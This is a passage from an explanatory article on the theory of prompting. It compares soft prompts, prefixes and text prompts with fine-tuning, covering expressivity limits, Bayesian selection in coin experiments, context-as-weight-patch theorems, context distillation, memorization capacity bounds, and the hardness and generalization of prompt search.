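The proof that relative attention cannot change holds for a single layer. A prefix at the first layer alters what the second layer receives, and can thereby alter how positions attend to each other there. Let α_i be the share of attention that position i gives to the prefix in the first layer, t_i its output without the prefix, and μ the prefix's value. Petrov and colleagues leave out the feed-forward step for simplicity, so position i enters the second layer as α_iμ + (1 − α_i)t_i. The second layer scores position i against position j by multiplying their vectors together through a frozen matrix H. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

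α_iα_j μᵀHμ + (1 − α_i)α_j t_iᵀHμ + α_i(1 − α_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀHt_j.

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term can raise the score of a particular token j, so a prefix might well turn attention shares of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.4 and 0.6 at this layer. But t_i and t_j multiply each other only in the last term, through H, which fine-tuning can change but a prefix cannot. A prefix can therefore make one token attract more attention from the others, but it has little control over which tokens attend to which.

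With feed-forward steps and more layers, the effects become too complicated for a calculation like this, so Petrov and colleagues ran an experiment. They took a four-layer model trained on the four tasks and again tried to teach it to count occurrences. LoRA reached 92%. A prefix of 12 vectors reached 0%, even though it has exactly as many adjustable numbers as LoRA, so its size alone does not explain the failure.

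In this comparison, Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward steps and left every attention matrix frozen. If the model needed new attention patterns to count, it got them because earlier layers passed on different vectors, and a prefix can change those vectors too. The single-layer proof therefore doesn't explain why the prefix failed. A suitable prefix may also exist that training did not find, as happened in one of Hsu and Lai's experiments.

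Petrov and colleagues write that they mostly studied toy problems, and that it remains to be seen how far the restrictions apply to large models, which pick up very complex behavior from very large datasets. A prompt might also be more powerful after the text than before it, because the model would then compute the prompt's deeper vectors from the text as well, but they leave this question open. In their October 2023 abstract, they wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". When they revised the paper in April 2024, they changed "cannot" to "may not be able to". In the first version, they also predicted that no number of translated sentences in a prompt would teach a model a language it had never seen, which goes far beyond anything they tested.

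### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar view from probability theory. Suppose a network learns to predict the next symbol in sequences that come from many different sources, without any label for the source. The best it can do is infer the source from the symbols so far. It starts from the proportions in which the sources occurred in training and updates them by Bayes' theorem:

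P(source | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | source) × P(source).

Its prediction is then the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. A network that predicts as well as possible must behave this way, whatever happens inside it, and small transformers come very close in experiments. On this account, a prompt is evidence about the source. No amount of evidence can raise a source's probability from zero, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that inputs only select.

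Genewein and colleagues tested the idea with coins. Each training sequence consisted of 100 flips of one coin, whose bias (its probability of heads) was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. For a prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips, this is 21/102, or 20.6%, and the next few flips hardly change it. A long enough prompt with 20% heads makes a predictor trained on coins of every bias predict as if the coin's bias were 0.2.

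Six flips are too few to make a network predict the 0.2 coin ideally. One head in six gives a prediction of 25%, no heads gives 12.5%, and the flips that follow keep changing the prediction. Genewein and colleagues tried every possible prompt of six flips on a one-layer transformer and on an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and none made either network ideal for this coin. A soft prompt of six learned vectors made both networks ideal for it. They trained the soft prompt on sequences of 50 flips, and it did only slightly worse on sequences of 200.

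The result was different when the target was a mixture of two coins. Someone picks a coin of bias 0.2 or a coin of bias 0.8, with equal chances, and flips it repeatedly. The ideal prediction for heads starts at 50% and should move quickly toward 20% or 80%. After six heads and four tails, the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin is the one with bias 0.8, and the ideal prediction is 76%. By Laplace's rule, the predictor trained on all coins gives 58%, because it still assigns high probability to roughly fair coins.

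No sequence of flips can turn the second predictor into the first. A prompt with k heads in n flips multiplies the starting probability of each bias θ by

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and this expression has a single peak, at k/n. The mixture needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with little in between. A prompt with as many heads as tails puts the peak at 0.5, a bias that neither coin has, and any other prompt favors one side. So although training covered both coins, no prompt can leave the predictor sure that it faces one of the two and undecided about which.

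This argument covers only prompts made of flips. Bayes' theorem sets no limit on what a soft prompt can do to the network, because a soft prompt is not a possible observation. In the experiments, soft prompts of six vectors improved the predictions for the mixture but still left them short of the ideal, and 25 vectors did not solve the problem. Full fine-tuning reached the ideal on both networks, and LoRA did so on the transformer.

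Some training distributions allow exceptions. If training had used only the two coins in equal numbers, the network would already be the right predictor, and a balanced prompt would leave it unchanged. If training had left out all biases between one third and two thirds, a balanced prompt would preserve the gap and therefore both peaks. Genewein and colleagues regard such cases as rare and rather artificial. Typical evidence narrows the range of likely sources, so only an atypical prompt can widen it.

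Their other limit concerns sources that are missing from training and behave unlike anything in it. A coin bias that did not occur in training does not count, because the network handles it like similar biases. For the largest language models, nobody knows the distribution of sources in the training data, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what would be substantially new. This is a weakness of the selection view, because whenever a prompt works, defenders of the view can say that the skill must already have been there. The sorting experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters chose exactly which tasks to train the model on.

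### Soft prompts on untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts on networks with random weights, and the result is hard to fit into either account. An untrained transformer has no abilities from training for a prompt to select, but with six learned vectors placed before its input, it came close to ideal predictions for the mixture of two coins. It did the same for coins of every bias, a task that requires something like a running count of heads.

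Genewein and colleagues trained the prompt itself, adjusting the 768 numbers in its six vectors over 1,000 steps, using 256,000 sequences in all. The learning that would normally go into the weights went into the prompt instead. The skill was also less robust than a trained one, because the predictions got worse quickly after the 50 flips used in tuning. LoRA was very effective on the same untrained transformer.

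Architecture seems to matter, since soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM, although the LSTM and the transformer had behaved much alike after training. Genewein and colleagues infer that fairly complex ways of learning from context are easily available in an untrained transformer. Neither ordinary prompts made of flips nor the more restricted learned prefixes they tried could elicit them. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that every kind of input only selects trained abilities, but it gives no reason to think that text could elicit untrained ones.

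### Which weights each theorem assumes

The universality construction in Petrov's thesis does not change attention within the text, so it does not conflict with the limit on prefixes. The main theorems also make different assumptions about the weights and about what the model reads besides the prompt.

| Result | Weights | Input besides the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrov and colleagues (2023): no prefix changes relative attention within the text | Any, for one attention layer | Text of any length |
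| Wang and colleagues: some datasets defeat every soft prompt | Given in advance, one layer | Two texts with the same last token |
| Qiu and colleagues: a prompt for every computable function | Chosen by hand, as an interpreter | A string of any length |
| Petrov and colleagues (2024): a prefix for every continuous function | Chosen by hand | One vector, or a sequence if there are more layers |
| Hsu and Lai: a soft prompt for every Hölder function | Random | One token |

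Weights chosen by hand can make the attention limit irrelevant. In the same paper as the sorting experiments, Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector has one entry for each possible input token, and that entry specifies the model's reply to the token. Changing the entries changes the replies without changing attention. Petrov and colleagues doubt that trained models work like this, and they point out that someone who already had a table of all the right answers would not need a learning algorithm. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, adds that the guarantee for prefixes does not imply that training could find those prefixes.

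Hsu and Lai's theorem uses a network whose weights nobody chose, which makes it look like a more serious challenge. But the network receives a single query token after the prompt, so the text has no other tokens whose relative attention a prompt might need to change. In the formula above, their construction pushes λ almost to 1, so t, the part that comes from the text, nearly disappears. This leaves a weighted average of the prompt's values, with attention weights that change with the query. In the example with x², the query 1.2 gives 73% of its attention to the vector for the sample point 1, while the query 0.2 would give 77% to the vector for 0. The construction depends entirely on this freedom to vary the average with the query, which Petrov and colleagues' trained prefixes hardly used.

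The limit returns when the same network reads several tokens. With one attention layer, one head and no feed-forward step, only the last token's query determines how attention divides among the prompt vectors. The prompt therefore moves the outputs for all texts that end in the same token toward the same weighted average of its values. The sum of the exponentiated prompt scores, which sets the prompt's weight relative to the text's, is also the same for all these texts. If the output is a single number, a prompt can adjust only these two shared quantities, however many vectors it has, so it usually cannot produce three chosen outputs for three texts that end in the same token.

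Wang and colleagues found a failure of this kind with only two examples. For a one-layer transformer whose weights meet some mild conditions, they constructed two texts that end in the same token and chose a desired output for each. No soft prompt of any length makes the model produce both outputs. Hsu and Lai leave functions of whole sequences to future work, and a single layer like theirs will not be enough for those functions.

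Text prompts face a further restriction. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer has a prompt for every possible combination of answers if the prompt's length can grow no faster than some power of the answers' length. Their proof uses two questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model cannot give each question its own answer with high probability. Suitable prompts do exist if the answers have a maximum length and the transformer's designer knows the questions in advance.

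Yu and colleagues say that their negative theorem does not contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem because Qiu and colleagues used a specially constructed transformer. That can't be the whole explanation, since the negative theorem also covers constructed transformers. Two other differences seem more important. In Qiu and colleagues' transformer, attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, so a long prompt does not dilute it, whereas Yu and colleagues use ordinary softmax. Qiu and colleagues also let the model write out intermediate steps before the answer, while Yu and colleagues require the answer at once.

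None of these theorems describes a large language model after ordinary training, whose weights are neither random nor built to run programs. The closest evidence for such a model is Gemini's success in following 2,027 unfamiliar rules from its prompt. On the selection view, Gemini had already learned to follow written rules, and the prompt selected this ability. That is probably true, but the prompt also supplied the rules. When a trained ability is general enough, the input specifies most of the task.

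Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, a theoretical predictor called Solomonoff's mixture, which gives some starting probability to every source that a computer program could simulate. For any such source, including the mixture of two coins, some prompt brings the predictor's next predictions arbitrarily close to the source's. For this predictor, it is true both that inputs only select existing abilities and that the right input can do anything, because no computable ability is missing. The proof uses longer and longer samples from the source as prompts, and these may have to be extremely long. Whether short prompts would work is an open problem.

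## The view that context and weight changes are the same thing

The first two views treat an input and a weight change as different things, and disagree about how much an input can do. On a third view, they are the same thing described in two ways, because a prompt already acts as a temporary change to the model's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with a theorem about transformer layers, also called blocks. For any given query, a block with a context gives exactly the same output as the same block without the context but with one feed-forward weight matrix changed.

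### The patch and why it works

Let x be the query, the token from which the model makes its next prediction, and let C be the context that precedes it. A(x) is the attention output at the position of x when the model receives x alone, and A(C, x) is the output when it also receives C. In the simplest version of the block, the feed-forward step starts by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, and everything after that depends only on the product. The context can therefore affect the block's output only through the difference

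δ = A(C, x) − A(x).

To do without the context, we need a matrix ΔW, which we can call a patch, such that (W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(C, x). The rest of the block then receives the same numbers as before. Dherin and colleagues use

ΔW = (Wδ)A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²,

where A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row and |A(x)| is its length, which must not be zero. When this matrix multiplies A(x), the product A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator, which leaves Wδ. So (W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(x) + Wδ = W A(C, x), as required.

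The patch is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, which means all its rows are multiples of a single row. LoRA also adds a low-rank matrix, though its rank is usually somewhat higher. Many other matrices satisfy the condition, but the patch has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also doesn't change what W does to any vector perpendicular to A(x).

Suppose vectors have two entries, W is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector as it is), and the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. Then δ is (0, 1), and the patch has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), the same change the context made, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

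### A new patch for every query

The last property becomes a problem when the query changes. Suppose a second query has the attention output (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The first patch leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second query needs its own patch, with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding both patches to W gives a matrix whose entries are all 1, which is right for both queries. Now take a third query, unrelated to the context, whose attention output is (1, 1) with or without it. The combined matrix sends it to (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). What a matrix does to (1, 0) and (0, 1) determines what it does to (1, 1), whereas a context can affect the three queries in unrelated ways. Dherin and colleagues therefore conclude that a single fixed change of weights cannot, in general, reproduce a context exactly.

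The model also never computes the patch. Its weights remain W, and it reaches A(C, x) by attending to the context as usual. To calculate the patch, we must first run the model with the context, which already does the work the patch would replace. If we delete the context, δ becomes zero and so does the patch.

The theorem guarantees an equivalent patch for every context, but not the reverse, because a context can produce only those values of δ that the frozen attention step can compute from some text. The theorem is therefore compatible with Petrov and colleagues' experiments, in which no trained prefix got a small transformer to count digits. Each prefix was equivalent to some change of weights for each query, but not to the changes that counting requires. The theorem also holds for a meaningless prompt, for a network with random weights, and for a recurrent layer in place of attention,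 so the existence of a patch is not evidence that the model has learned anything from its context.

### Other block designs

Real transformer blocks also have skip connections, which carry a vector past a processing step and add it to the result. The attention output therefore reaches the next layer by two routes, one through the feed-forward step and one around it. The patch to W corrects only the route through the feed-forward step. To correct the route around it, Dherin and colleagues add δ to the bias, a vector of constants that the feed-forward step adds at the end.

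*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the original result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to the standard arrangement of skip connections and normalization. The patched and unpatched versions of a five-layer model trained on linear regression agreed very closely.

Many current language models have no bias to absorb the second correction. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that other weights can absorb it, such as the feed-forward step's output matrix or a vector that scales that step's output. Their proof covers the designs of the open model families Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral. The one exception they found is a block that always rescales its feed-forward output to the same length and has no trainable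 scale, and they know of no real model built this way.

They tested the result on the billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, using a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For every new token, they computed new weights that incorporated the prompt and all the tokens generated so far, then ran the patched model without that context. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model always chose the same token as the original. In 16-bit arithmetic, it did so 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%.

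These tests confirm the algebra but can't show how the model works. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that in theory a patch to the last layer alone could reproduce the context's whole effect. They describe their result as a way to understand how a context affects each token, and do not claim that transformers carry out these updates.

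### In-context learning as gradient descent

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces a measure of error called the loss. If a context's patches moved the weights along the same path, context and fine-tuning would have much more in common than equal outputs. Dherin and colleagues add a context's tokens one at a time, compute the patch after each, and show that the resulting sequence of weights has the form of gradient descent, with a different loss at each step.

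In their revised version, they caution that this form means little by itself, because any sequence of changes can be written this way. For example, the numbers 5, 7 and 4 follow gradient descent with a step size of 1 if the loss is −2w at the first step and 3w at the second. They argue that the form is interesting because each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output. They also took a small transformer trained only on linear regression and compared fine-tuning it on a set of examples with giving it the same examples as context. The error fell in much the same way, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence of a real resemblance, though only for a one-layer model on a very simple task.

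The comparison goes back at least to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who studied attention without softmax. Suppose the context contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, and we want to fit a linear model y = Ux to them. If U starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error makes the prediction for a new input x equal to

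(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x),

where η is the step size. Attention without softmax computes the same sum if x is the query, the inputs xᵢ are the keys and the outputs yᵢ are the values. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η/N = 0.2, the gradient step gives U = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The attention layer gets 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6, without ever computing U.

von Oswald and colleagues then trained single layers of this kind on random regression problems, and the trained layers performed identically to a step of gradient descent. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Context Collapse*, from 2026, still builds on this line of work: *Context Collapse* (2026) treats a transformer's forward pass as gradient-based optimization.

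In this construction, the gradient step changes U, a tiny model that is only implicit in the attention layer's arithmetic, while the transformer's own weights stay the same. In 2023, Damai Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that examples in the context affect a GPT-style language model much as fine-tuning on them would, but this claim has not held up well.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). They compared the direction in which the examples moved a model's attention outputs with the direction in which fine-tuning moved them, where a score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On five datasets, trained models scored between 0.04 and 0.17. Models with random weights, which cannot learn from examples, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The original study normalized the outputs before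 comparing them, and Deutch and colleagues calculate that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 after this step.

Deutch and colleagues also identify a basic difference in how information flows. When a model reads examples, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers, but a gradient step on that layer's weights also depends on later layers. A version of fine-tuning without this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, but the similarity scores were still low. The researchers say a looser correspondence may exist.

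Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that some transformers' ability to simulate gradient descent does not show that language models do so. Gradient descent on the average error gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's predictions varied with the order of the examples in its context, and varied more than when the model was fine-tuned with common variants of gradient descent. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. It classified 42% of news articles correctly with eight examples and 69% with 512, and the latter was roughly what a few examples in the context achieved.

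None of these objections affects the theorem about patches. If the order of the examples changes A(C, x), it changes the patch in the same way, because the patch is defined from A(C, x). But for the same reason, the theorem cannot support the claim that reading examples is a form of fine-tuning.

### One patch for all queries

A context would be much more like an ordinary weight change if one patch could approximate its effect on every query. To look for such a patch, Dherin and colleagues collected the exact patches for a sample of queries and fitted a single matrix to them by least squares. On linear regression with a one-layer transformer, a patch made from few queries worked for those queries but not for others. As they increased the sample toward 100 queries, the gap between sampled and other queries shrank, and the patched model's outputs approached those of the model with the context.

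In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the small Gemma 3 model. For example, they removed the instruction "Multiply the numbers:" and tried to patch the weights so that the model would answer "3, 4, 7" with 84. They usually needed only five or ten sample inputs to compute a patch.

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
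| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up entries in an invented dictionary of 32 | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure how close the output is in meaning to a reference, and the other scores count correct answers. In another task, rewriting toxic sentences, the patched model removed as much toxicity as the prompted one but kept somewhat less of the original meaning.

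The patches for simple instructions are therefore quite good, but the dictionary patch is sensitive to wording. When the test questions were worded differently from those used to compute the patch, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%. With only four entries, it fell from 100% to 83.3%. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and better methods may reduce it. For now, the patch seems to store answers to particular forms of question more than the dictionary itself.

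### Context distillation

A more common way to move a prompt's effect into the weights is to train the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this method under the name context distillation. The training minimizes

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where p₀(X | C) is the probability that the original model gives to a text X after the prompt C, and p_θ(X) is the probability that the model in training gives to X without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they are equal. The texts come from a large general collection, so the model learns the prompt's effect on many inputs.

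Distillation trains a model to respond as if it had just read the prompt, while fine-tuning on the prompt itself makes the model more likely to produce similar text. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list and then given an empty context is more likely to produce such lists, but it does not predict that the text will start with 64.

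The prompt in the 2021 experiments consisted of 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. In large models, distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost a little of the prompt's benefit.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) distilled task instructions with examples into a model with 11 billion weights. Before distillation, the model scored 43.4 with the instructions and 9.0 without them on ten language tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three quarters of the gain from the instructions, and processed 11 times fewer tokens. They also distilled the model's own written working. The model first added eight-digit numbers step by step, then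 learned to give the sum directly.

A distilled model can do better than the prompted one. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes answers without the prompt, and a copy that has the prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token. On medical questions, a Llama model with three billion weights got 59.4% right without a prompt, 66.4% with one and 76.3% after distillation. A perfect copy of the prompt's effect would have scored 66.4%. The model practiced on questions from the same dataset, so the training probably taught it something besides the prompt, even though it wasn't given the correct answers.

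The result also depends on what the model is trained to reproduce. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers trained facts into a model's weights with an ordinary text-prediction objective. The model picked up the format of the text, and its reasoning broke down no matter how little training it received. When they instead distilled a conclusion into a small LoRA-style module as a way of behaving, the model performed as well as it did with the conclusion in its context, and its reasoning stayed intact.

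## How much an input can carry and whether it can be found

A proof that a suitable input exists is of little use if the input is too long for the context or nobody can find it. The universality theorems show that such inputs exist, while people who say that inputs only select abilities usually mean prompts that someone could actually write or search for. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on how much an input can carry and how hard it is to find a good one.

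### Counting prompts

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 4 tokens, reads one token and replies with one. Each of the 4 inputs can get any of 4 replies, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from input to reply. A single token placed before the input has only 4 possible values, so with frozen weights, changing it can produce at most 4 of the 256 maps. A prompt would need at least 4 tokens to produce all 256. By the same count, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 would need a prompt of at least 32,000 tokens to make every map available, or at least about a billion tokens if the inputs were two tokens long.

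A soft vector has no such limit in principle. In the lookup-table transformer that Petrov and colleagues constructed in 2023, one vector can choose any of the 256 maps. For example, the vector (2/4, 2/4, 1/4, 4/4) makes the model answer tokens 1 and 2 with token 2, token 3 with token 1, and token 4 with itself. They found a smaller advantage in LLaMA-7B, an ordinarily trained model. When they used each of its 32,000 tokens as the whole prompt, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one soft vector, they found 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens, and there may be many more.

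The same kind of count applies to weights, which can hold far more information. Eight billion weights of 16 bits each hold 128 billion bits, while 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 hold about 17,000.

These counts limit how many behaviors a prompt can choose among, but each behavior can be as complicated as the weights allow. "Translate into French" is a few tokens long and determines the output for any number of sentences, because the weights already encode how to translate into French. The universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues likewise needs only a finite program to handle inputs of any length. The prompt must be long when the task requires something like a list of unrelated facts that the weights do not contain.

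### What one vector can carry

In theory, a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,930 tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's capacity frozen models can use. For each text, they trained one vector to make the model reproduce that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, but only up to 792 tokens for strings of random words. The model can predict much of a book without the vector, so the vector has to supply less information per token. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. In the one-billion-weight Llama model, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, the reduction was about 2,100 bits, or 6% of the theoretical capacity.

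Kuratov and colleagues accepted 99% accuracy and supplied the correct earlier tokens when testing each prediction. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors fell mostly on the first two tokens, so a model continuing from its own output usually went wrong at once. They instead lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. By this stricter standard, one vector still held 1,438 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B.

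How much a vector can carry also depends on the frozen model. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layer and briefly retrained it to repair the cut, one vector held 119 tokens. With eight layers it held 625, and with all 36 it held 774.

A vector that makes a model recite a text does not necessarily help it use the text. Tarasov and colleagues kept the original passages in the context and placed such vectors before them. On a test where the model chose the most plausible of four continuations, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%. On an exam where it had to write out its answers, it gave no valid ones. A random vector in the same place did almost no harm.

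### A bound on memorization

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved a limit on how many input–output pairs a soft prompt can make any fixed transformer memorize, whether its weights were trained or designed. The limit applies when the outputs may be any vectors up to length r and the model must match each one to within an error ε.

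Their proof is also a count. Assume that a change in the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much. Two prompts that lie close enough together then have nearly the same effect, which leaves a finite number of prompts worth distinguishing. This number grows exponentially with the number of vectors in the prompt, p, and the number of possible lists of k outputs grows exponentially with k. If each output is a single vector, a prompt can reach only a small fraction of the lists once k is well above

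p × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε).

For example, if L is 1,000 and r is 30 times ε, the ratio of logarithms is about 4.95, so a prompt of 100 vectors cannot cover most lists of much more than 495 pairs. Doubling the prompt doubles this limit, while making the model ten times as sensitive adds only 100 pairs. No encoding can therefore beat listing the pairs in the prompt by more than a constant factor. Kuratov and colleagues' measurements fit this roughly linear growth: with the small Llama model, they stored 512 tokens in one vector and 7,168 in 16.

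Meyer and colleagues also prove a ceiling that no prompt length can overcome. Attention averages over the context, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the proportion of each kind of vector in it, and limited precision allows only so many different proportions. They present this as a formal explanation of why language models struggle with long contexts, but the ceiling is too high to explain failures at a few thousand tokens. It grows roughly as (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is the number of entries in a vector. Even if 2Lr were only 10, a model with 4,096 entries per vector would have a ceiling of around 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ pairs.

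Guarantees of success can be just as impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one earlier construction, with vectors the size of those in the language model BERT, needs a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorize two pairs.

### Why finding a prompt can be hard

Even if a good text prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that, given a transformer and a finite set of questions with their answers, deciding whether any prompt within a length limit gets the model's error below a given level is NP-complete. The limit is some fixed power of the answers' length. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

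The proof turns a known hard problem, called 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. For any such list, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer whose vocabulary has a token for each variable. Its attention averages over the context and so measures how often each token occurs. A variable counts as true if its token is frequent in the prompt and false if it is missing. The model has to output a fixed sequence, and at each step it gives the right token a high probability only if the prompt satisfies one more condition. A working prompt therefore amounts to a solution of the 3-SAT problem. (Assignments that make every variable true or every variable false need a separate check, which is easy.)

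The problem is hard even with a single question and answer. That case would be trivial with an ordinary language model, since a user could write the answer in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but the constructed transformer can't follow such a request.

We should therefore not expect a search method that always finds the best prompt quickly, or that can always tell us when no suitable prompt exists. But useful prompts for trained models may still be easy to find. Programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems that arise in engineering, and Yu and colleagues say that their result does not extend to searches that settle for a good prompt instead of the best one. Worst-case hardness is also not a reason to prefer changing the weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of three units is NP-complete, yet gradient descent successfully trains enormous networks.

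### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues also examine how a prompt's length should compare with the answer's.

If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the average error per token. As the model writes, its own output fills the context and takes attention away from the prompt. There are also fewer short prompts than long answers, so no short prompt can produce some of the long answers. But a small effect on the average can still change the whole output. A request for French may matter most for the first few words, after which the French already written keeps the model writing in French. The theorem is more of an obstacle when every part of a long answer is hard for the model, as in a proof.

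With a very long prompt, the question gets too little attention. Suppose a question has 20 tokens, and each gets 1,000 times as much attention as a token of the prompt. The question then gets 95% of the attention if the prompt has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.2% if it has ten million. Yu and colleagues prove that for any transformer, a long enough prompt that produces a given answer to one question will produce it almost as readily for any other question with the same length and last token. That length depends on the model and may be far beyond the contexts people use.

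They tried three kinds of prompt on 90 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high school students. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt outlined the solution to the given problem in about a tenth of the full solution's length. The long prompt contained the outlines for all 90 problems.

| Model | No prompt | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
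| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The long prompt did worse than the medium one because the models sometimes followed the outline for a different problem. It still helped a great deal, so the models could still find the question in it. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether prompts can replace training, because the researchers made the outlines from the solutions, so much of the problem-solving was done before the models received the prompt.

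### When prompt search succeeds

A program that searches for a prompt scores candidate prompts on a set of examples, and the one that scores best may work well only on those examples. In one experiment in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 40% to 80% for the examples it used, but only from 20% to 50% for new ones.

Longer prompts make this worse because they leave more room to memorize. Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a prompt's success rates on N examples and on new questions differ by at most

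(√(8n ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √N,

where n is the maximum prompt length and T the size of the vocabulary. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to prompt length, and they construct a case in which fewer would not be enough. For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a gap of at most ten percentage points, the formula asks for about 176,000 examples at 95% confidence. This is so many because the guarantee covers every string of 20 tokens, including nonsense. A search among sensible instructions has far fewer ways to go wrong.

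Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, used just two examples to find a prompt that generalized. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write system prompts for a second, frozen copy that answered questions, and rewarded prompts that led to correct answers. This training raised accuracy on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 35.0% to 39.5%. When they used all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, as examples, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose only from 47.0% to 47.2%.

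To explain the difference, they split the variation in the candidates' scores into two parts. For a single question, the expected variance is

((N − 1)/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where N is now the number of candidate prompts, M the number of answers sampled for each, pᵢ the true success rate with prompt i, and p̄ the average of these rates. The first term is noise from sampling, and the second comes from real differences between the prompts. Search works when the real differences are large enough to stand out. If two prompts have true success rates of 50% and 54%, and each gets a score from 30 answers, a typical score is off by about nine points, so the worse prompt will often win. On IFBench the real differences were larger than the noise, while on AIME they were smaller.

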